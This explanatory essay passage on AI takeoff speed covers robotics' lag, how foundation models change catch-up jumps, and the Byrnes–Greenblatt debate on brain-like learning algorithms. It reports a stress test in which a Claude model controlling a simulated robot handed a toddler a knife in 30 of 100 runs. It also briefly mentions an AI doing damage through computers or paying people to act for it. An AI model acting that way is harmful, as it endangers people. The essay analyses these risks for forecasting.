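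But an hour of video is not equivalent to an hour of reading, and a robot may not need to learn everything from robot data. GPT-6 Astra's understanding of language and space came from other data, and it outscored every specialist on average. Its failures are consistent with a narrower version of Goldberg's concern, because text and pictures contain little information about force, friction and timing.

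GR00T 2 also learns new tasks from very few examples. According to NVIDIA's own figures, its success rate on 50 tasks new to the robot was 40 percent without demonstrations, 71 percent after one per task and 95 percent after five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot data. But demonstrations don't help every kind of model. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one example of each task, its overall success rate fell.

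Evidence for scaling laws is weaker. In language models, these laws predict how much performance will improve with more data. When NVIDIA added more human video, GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent. The extra video helped, but two reported points on a measure of partial progress aren't enough to predict how much the next tenfold increase would add.

If Goldberg's plan works, the data shortage could end quickly. A fleet of 100,000 robots running around the clock would record 100,000 years of experience in one year. Companies will build such a fleet only once robots are useful enough to pay for themselves. Data may therefore accumulate slowly while few people buy robots, then faster once robots pass that threshold and each sale provides data that improves the next robot.

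### What kind of lag is this?

Robotics isn't behind simply because it was neglected. Forty specialist systems were competing on RoboDojo before Astra arrived, and a robot-learning conference in November received thousands of papers. The field resembled protein structure prediction before AlphaFold 2, with many teams at work but little attention from the companies that had the strongest general models. Those companies are now giving robotics more attention. Yi cites a report that OpenAI has moved its robotics researchers into the team that builds its main models.

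The remaining problems in robotics seem to go beyond a lack of attention. In one NVIDIA study, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action, while a small version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.12 seconds, roughly 150 times less. Large models also don't fit on board a robot, so a robot that relies on one couldn't choose actions if it lost its internet connection.

One way to avoid the delay is to have a general model write the robot's program in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a test of this approach on eight tasks, with no involvement from the model once the robot started working. The approach suits repetitive work better than work in a home where people often move the furniture.

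Physical common sense is another weakness. In RoboColiseum, a simulated contest in October, the four general models beat specialists at following instructions and understanding space, but a specialist beat all four at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The models may therefore already have some of the missing ability, and better instructions could bring it out suddenly.

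Reliability matters more for robots than for chatbots because some physical mistakes, such as breaking a plate, can't be undone. A robot that does 200 tasks a day and succeeds at 95 percent of them fails ten times a day. At 99.9 percent, it fails about once every five days. Recovering from mistakes can close much of this gap. When NVIDIA added a reasoning model to check GR00T 2's work and deal with dropped parts, the success rate at assembling toys rose from 71–84 percent to 97–98 percent.

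Safety may take longer. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both in text and while controlling a simulated robot. The models were almost always harmless in text, but in the simulation Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. Still, good behaviour in conversation evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour when controlling a robot.

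### What would a sudden jump look like?

Playground makes the boldest forecast. The best language model completes about one in ten of Playground's hardest real-robot tasks, at roughly 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. If the pace of improvement since September lasts another year, Playground expects it to complete about nine in ten, at 3 minutes and $12 each. The savings come entirely from fewer failures. If an attempt costs $11.50, each success costs $115 when one in ten attempts succeeds and about $13 when nine in ten do. At the slower two-year pace, the model would complete only about a quarter of the tasks.

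The fast forecast rests on less than three months of data and a few releases, two of which came eight days apart. If those gains came from the first serious attempts to train general models for robots, they may not be repeated. Optimistic predictions about robots also have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

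Robot software could still improve abruptly for owners of existing robots, because a company can send an update to all of them overnight. But the effect on the economy would depend on how many suitable robots there were. Suppose there were 100,000, and an update made them as good as people at most manual work. If manufacturers doubled the number every year, it would take ten years to reach 100 million. Tripling it every year would take a little over six years, and a tenfold increase every year would take three.

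Robots that help build other robots could raise the growth rate, as could AI that designs better factories. But manufacturers would still need motors, metal and electricity, which a software update doesn't supply. The lag in robotics would therefore probably slow a takeoff in physical output even if robot software caught up in a month. It offers much less protection from an AI that can do its damage through computers, or persuade and pay people to do physical tasks for it.

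## Will using foundation models everywhere put an end to catch-up jumps?

Using foundation models everywhere probably won't end catch-up jumps, though it should make jumps like the one in Go rarer. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. DeepMind's jumps in Go and protein structure relied partly on methods that other fields already used. Today the same few models write code, prove theorems and control robots, and people try each new one on unfamiliar tasks within weeks. If jumps come from methods that haven't spread yet, and new methods now spread almost at once, lagging fields should run out of existing methods to adopt.

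This argument depends on two doubtful assumptions: that the frontier won't speed up much, and that slow spreading is the only way for unused gains to build up.

### Shorter delays and a faster frontier

A simple formula illustrates how large a jump might be when a domain first adopts a general method:

size of jump = pace of the frontier × delay before import

The formula assumes that the domain makes no progress of its own in the meantime and that the whole gain carries over. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which used the attention technique from language models, competed in the 2020 protein contest about three years after the 2017 transformer design. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year.

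| Pace of the frontier | Three-year delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 42 points | 3.5 points |
| 28 points a year | 84 points | 7 points |
| 140 points a year | 420 points | 35 points |

At today's pace, cutting the delay from three years to three months shrinks the jump from 42 points to 3.5. But if the frontier moved ten times faster, a three-month delay would still produce a 35-point jump. Shorter delays end the jumps only if the frontier speeds up by a smaller factor than the delays shrink.

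AI could also shorten the delays, but only partly. Suppose a three-month delay consists of two months of technical work and one month of waiting for approval. If AI makes both frontier progress and the technical work ten times faster, the delay falls to 1.2 months, but the resulting jump is 14 points, still four times the original.

A domain that always runs three months behind the frontier improves as smoothly as the frontier does, so a steady delay doesn't cause jumps by itself. Jumps happen when a domain first adopts a general model, or when an organisation goes a long time without upgrading. After that first adoption, people can often upgrade just by switching to a newer model. This may be why AI caught up with people on a standard test of computer use without a jump.

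### A new method can lift every domain at once

Reasoning training is a recent example of a method with broad effects, since it sped up progress on most of the measures Epoch AI studied.

In the past, fields adopted new methods at different times, so their jumps partly averaged out. If all fields depend on the same models, a new method that improves those models could make every field jump at once. Foundation models may therefore replace many separate jumps with a few shared ones, which would matter much more for takeoff.

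In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander estimates the wait for such a method using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally important idea, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three years and about a 10 percent chance that it comes within one. The rule takes no account of how AI research works, and Alexander expects a shorter wait because the number of researchers is growing so fast.

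He doesn't expect a jump, though. He thinks AI companies will avoid risky new methods while larger language models keep improving. If the models stop improving, he expects the companies to try the proposals they already have, and progress to continue from where it left off at the same rate.

The prediction about the rate is the weakest part of his argument. Alexander notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies could now give a new method enormous computing power very quickly. That would remove the main reason the transformer's benefits arrived gradually. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the past importance of ideas that help more at larger scale as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from past progress. If the next big idea also helps more at larger scale,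 companies that already own the data centres could get in months what took years with the transformer.

### Abilities that users don't draw out

People can also leave gains unused in models they already have. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a lifelong programmer, had been using coding agents seriously for only a couple of weeks when the interview took place in early 2026. Byrnes, a full-time AI safety researcher, hadn't yet installed one. The agents could do in thirty minutes what would have taken the host a whole weekend of focused work. If that means 16 hours, the gain was 32-fold. Part of the gain came from recent improvements to the agents, but the host got all of it at once by starting to use them seriously.

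Better software around a model can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve repeatedly has language models propose changes to a program and builds on the ones that score best. TTT-Discover keeps training a model on the problem it is trying to solve. METR (2026) mentions both among many recent reports of AI contributions to difficult optimisation problems. It warns that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes.

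So there is little evidence about how large these gaps usually are. Anthropic's work on the AES cipher shows that they can matter, since its model found the improved attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look harder. But better instructions can't make a model exceed its abilities, and a trick that works on a popular model soon spreads to its other users. These gaps seem more likely to cause local discontinuities than a jump in AI as a whole.

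### Domains without enough data or ways to check answers

Some domains lag because they need something that no general method provides. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, describes two such shortages. Companies train models by trial and error on code and proofs because a computer can check the answers, but the models still struggle with open-ended work where it is hard to tell which action deserves the reward. World models, which predict how a scene will change after an action, are short of data. They need first-person video of everyday tasks, so start-ups pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The head of one start-up compares today's world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

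When somebody fills such a gap, the general ability that has built up in the meantime may suddenly become useful. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a way of checking answers can matter. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The proof has 17 million lines, likely more than all the Lean code people have ever written, and reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the steps.

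Law, management and much of science have no equivalent of Lean, which automatically checks mathematical proofs. If someone builds reliable checks for these fields, general models could improve at them very quickly. Supplying missing data can also lead to rapid improvement. NVIDIA's robot model became reliable at new tasks after a handful of demonstrations, so it must already have had most of the necessary skills.

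But general ability doesn't always build up while a shortage holds a domain back, and a model can score well without having the underlying skill. Transformer describes an experiment in which models learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, yet their internal maps of the city were full of impossible routes. More data of the same kind might not have fixed those maps.

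### Strong models that stay inside companies

In 2021 Christiano thought that AI projects were quickly becoming less able to surprise outsiders after long periods of private work. That prediction now looks wrong, because OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics results came from a model that outsiders couldn't use.

When a company holds back a model, every domain that depends on its products has to wait, and all of them can catch up on the day of the release. If the frontier moved ten times faster than it does today, holding back a model for two months would create a gap of about 23 points, which is about 20 months of progress at today's pace.

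Competition limits how long a company can keep a model private, because a company that waits too long loses customers to rivals with similar models. The limit would disappear if safety concerns or government restrictions kept all the strongest models private at the same time.

### Byrnes's neglected method

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that the next important method will be a learning algorithm similar to the brain's rather than a foundation model. He expects it to overtake language models after a long period of getting little attention.

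His main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. The instructions for the whole brain fit in the genome, yet the same design lets people learn to farm, do science and build rockets. People steering an unfamiliar robot by remote control get much better at it within a few hours. An AI that could learn this way could teach itself any field, so it might catch up in all of them without waiting for anyone to adapt it.

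Byrnes also guesses that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten NVIDIA H100 chips running at full speed could do that in about three weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it, and Byrnes doubts that governments could keep track of them.

He expects a sudden jump because of how such an AI would learn. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human writing, but he thinks they then have trouble going far beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Most of the research would go into getting it to do anything impressive, and a little more would then make it far more capable than people.

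Widespread use of foundation models makes this scenario worse. A rival method will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do something that language models can't, so the better language models become, the more capable a rival can be before anyone notices it.

### Would weaker versions come first?

In the most detailed reply in the discussion of Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt says he expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing power as the brain. He therefore expects somebody to run one on a huge cluster and use it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. He also doubts that a simple idea has to mean quick progress. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but it took many years of research to develop.

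Greenblatt thinks developers would also combine the new method with language models and train it on human writing, which would fill in the steps between weak and strong systems. Byrnes replies that imitation would get in the way of learning, just as a student who automatically repeated whatever the teacher said would learn less than one who stopped to say "huh?"

Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs, and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that this comparison favours his own view, because it suggests that language models will automate a large share of human work before a project with vast computing power overtakes them. The history of Go supports him, since DeepMind's programs, which needed a lot of computing power to train, came first, and KataGo greatly reduced that requirement only later.

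The main question in this disagreement is how much computing power the first skilled system uses. Greenblatt estimates that an AlphaZero-like program needs 30 to 300 times more training to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best players. An increase that large takes years of building or better algorithms if the first skilled version already fills a data centre. But if it runs on ten chips, 300 times more is only 3,000, which many companies already have.

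Another participant argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's algorithm should therefore have many parts, perhaps 20, that each help on their own, and an incomplete copy should work to some degree. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from simpler machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't move until the last piece is in place. Similarly, researchers who copy the brain's algorithm could see a sudden jump in performance once they have enough of the parts, even if evolution found the design gradually.

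Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, defends his view with the history of language models. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training less than ten times more efficient. As a check, he looks at a recent small model that matches GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the cost. He suggests the saving might come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 8-fold better data, 2.5-fold better tuning and only 5-fold better learning algorithms. Byrnes concludes that researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they adopt a method, so a new one wouldn't go through a long, inefficient early stage.

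That conclusion doesn't follow very strongly, because slow improvement might mean either that researchers are near the limit or that large improvements exist but are hard to find. Byrnes warns that the comparison is weak evidence and says he isn't an expert on training language models.

### Would investors notice in time?

Christiano's answer to this kind of scenario is that people fund a promising method in a valuable field well before it overtakes the old one. Events in 2026 support him. In the interview early that year, Byrnes called reinforcement learning, the branch of AI he is most worried about, "a forgotten backwater". But in April David Silver, who had led DeepMind's research on it, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up with no product. Silver wants to build superintelligence that learns from experience without imitating people, which is close to what Byrnes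 has in mind. Transformer reports that two start-ups working on world models, World Labs and AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion each.

The large companies are looking for new designs too. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study them. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing.

However, early investment makes progress gradual only if a lot of work remains. If Byrnes is right that at most 30 person-years remain after the first impressive result, a company with 100 researchers could finish in under four months, so investment would make the jump more abrupt. Byrnes also says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain's algorithm. If so, neglect is only part of his explanation, and the rest is a threshold that researchers haven't yet crossed despite the funding.

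### Have language models already gone too far?

Byrnes's scenario also requires language models to fall short of superintelligence, which looks less likely than it did in 2025. He no longer says that they will "plateau", because even chess programs keep getting better at chess, and he admits that he would probably have been surprised by how capable they are. But he still thinks they struggle more the further they get from what people have already done, and he argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that their abilities come mainly from imitation.

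In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why nobody had found the brain's algorithm. He wrote that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, yet the proof might turn out to be simple. The first proof is enormous, though a shorter one may exist. In producing it, an AI also went well beyond what people had proved, which is evidence that AI is not limited to what humans already know. Byrnes could answer that Lean checked every step, whereas people invented mathematics without such help.

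Learning on the job is a better example of a remaining weakness. Byrnes expects language models that train on their own conclusions to lock in their mistakes and get worse over time. Commenters on the interview reply that experiments and human review could catch many of these mistakes, and that a million copies of one model could gather experience for training the next. A reply to *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* cites a February 2026 method from the company Sakana that quickly updates a model from a document. None of this yet matches how people learn, but companies are clearly working on the problem.

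In mid-2025 Byrnes guessed that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years. By then, AI agents will probably be searching for it too. He doubts they will find it, and says he might not care if they did, because he worries about what happens after the method is found. But it would matter for the speed of takeoff. With many capable agents looking, a simple and powerful method would be less likely to stay hidden for long, and weaker AI would have changed the world a great deal before anyone found it.
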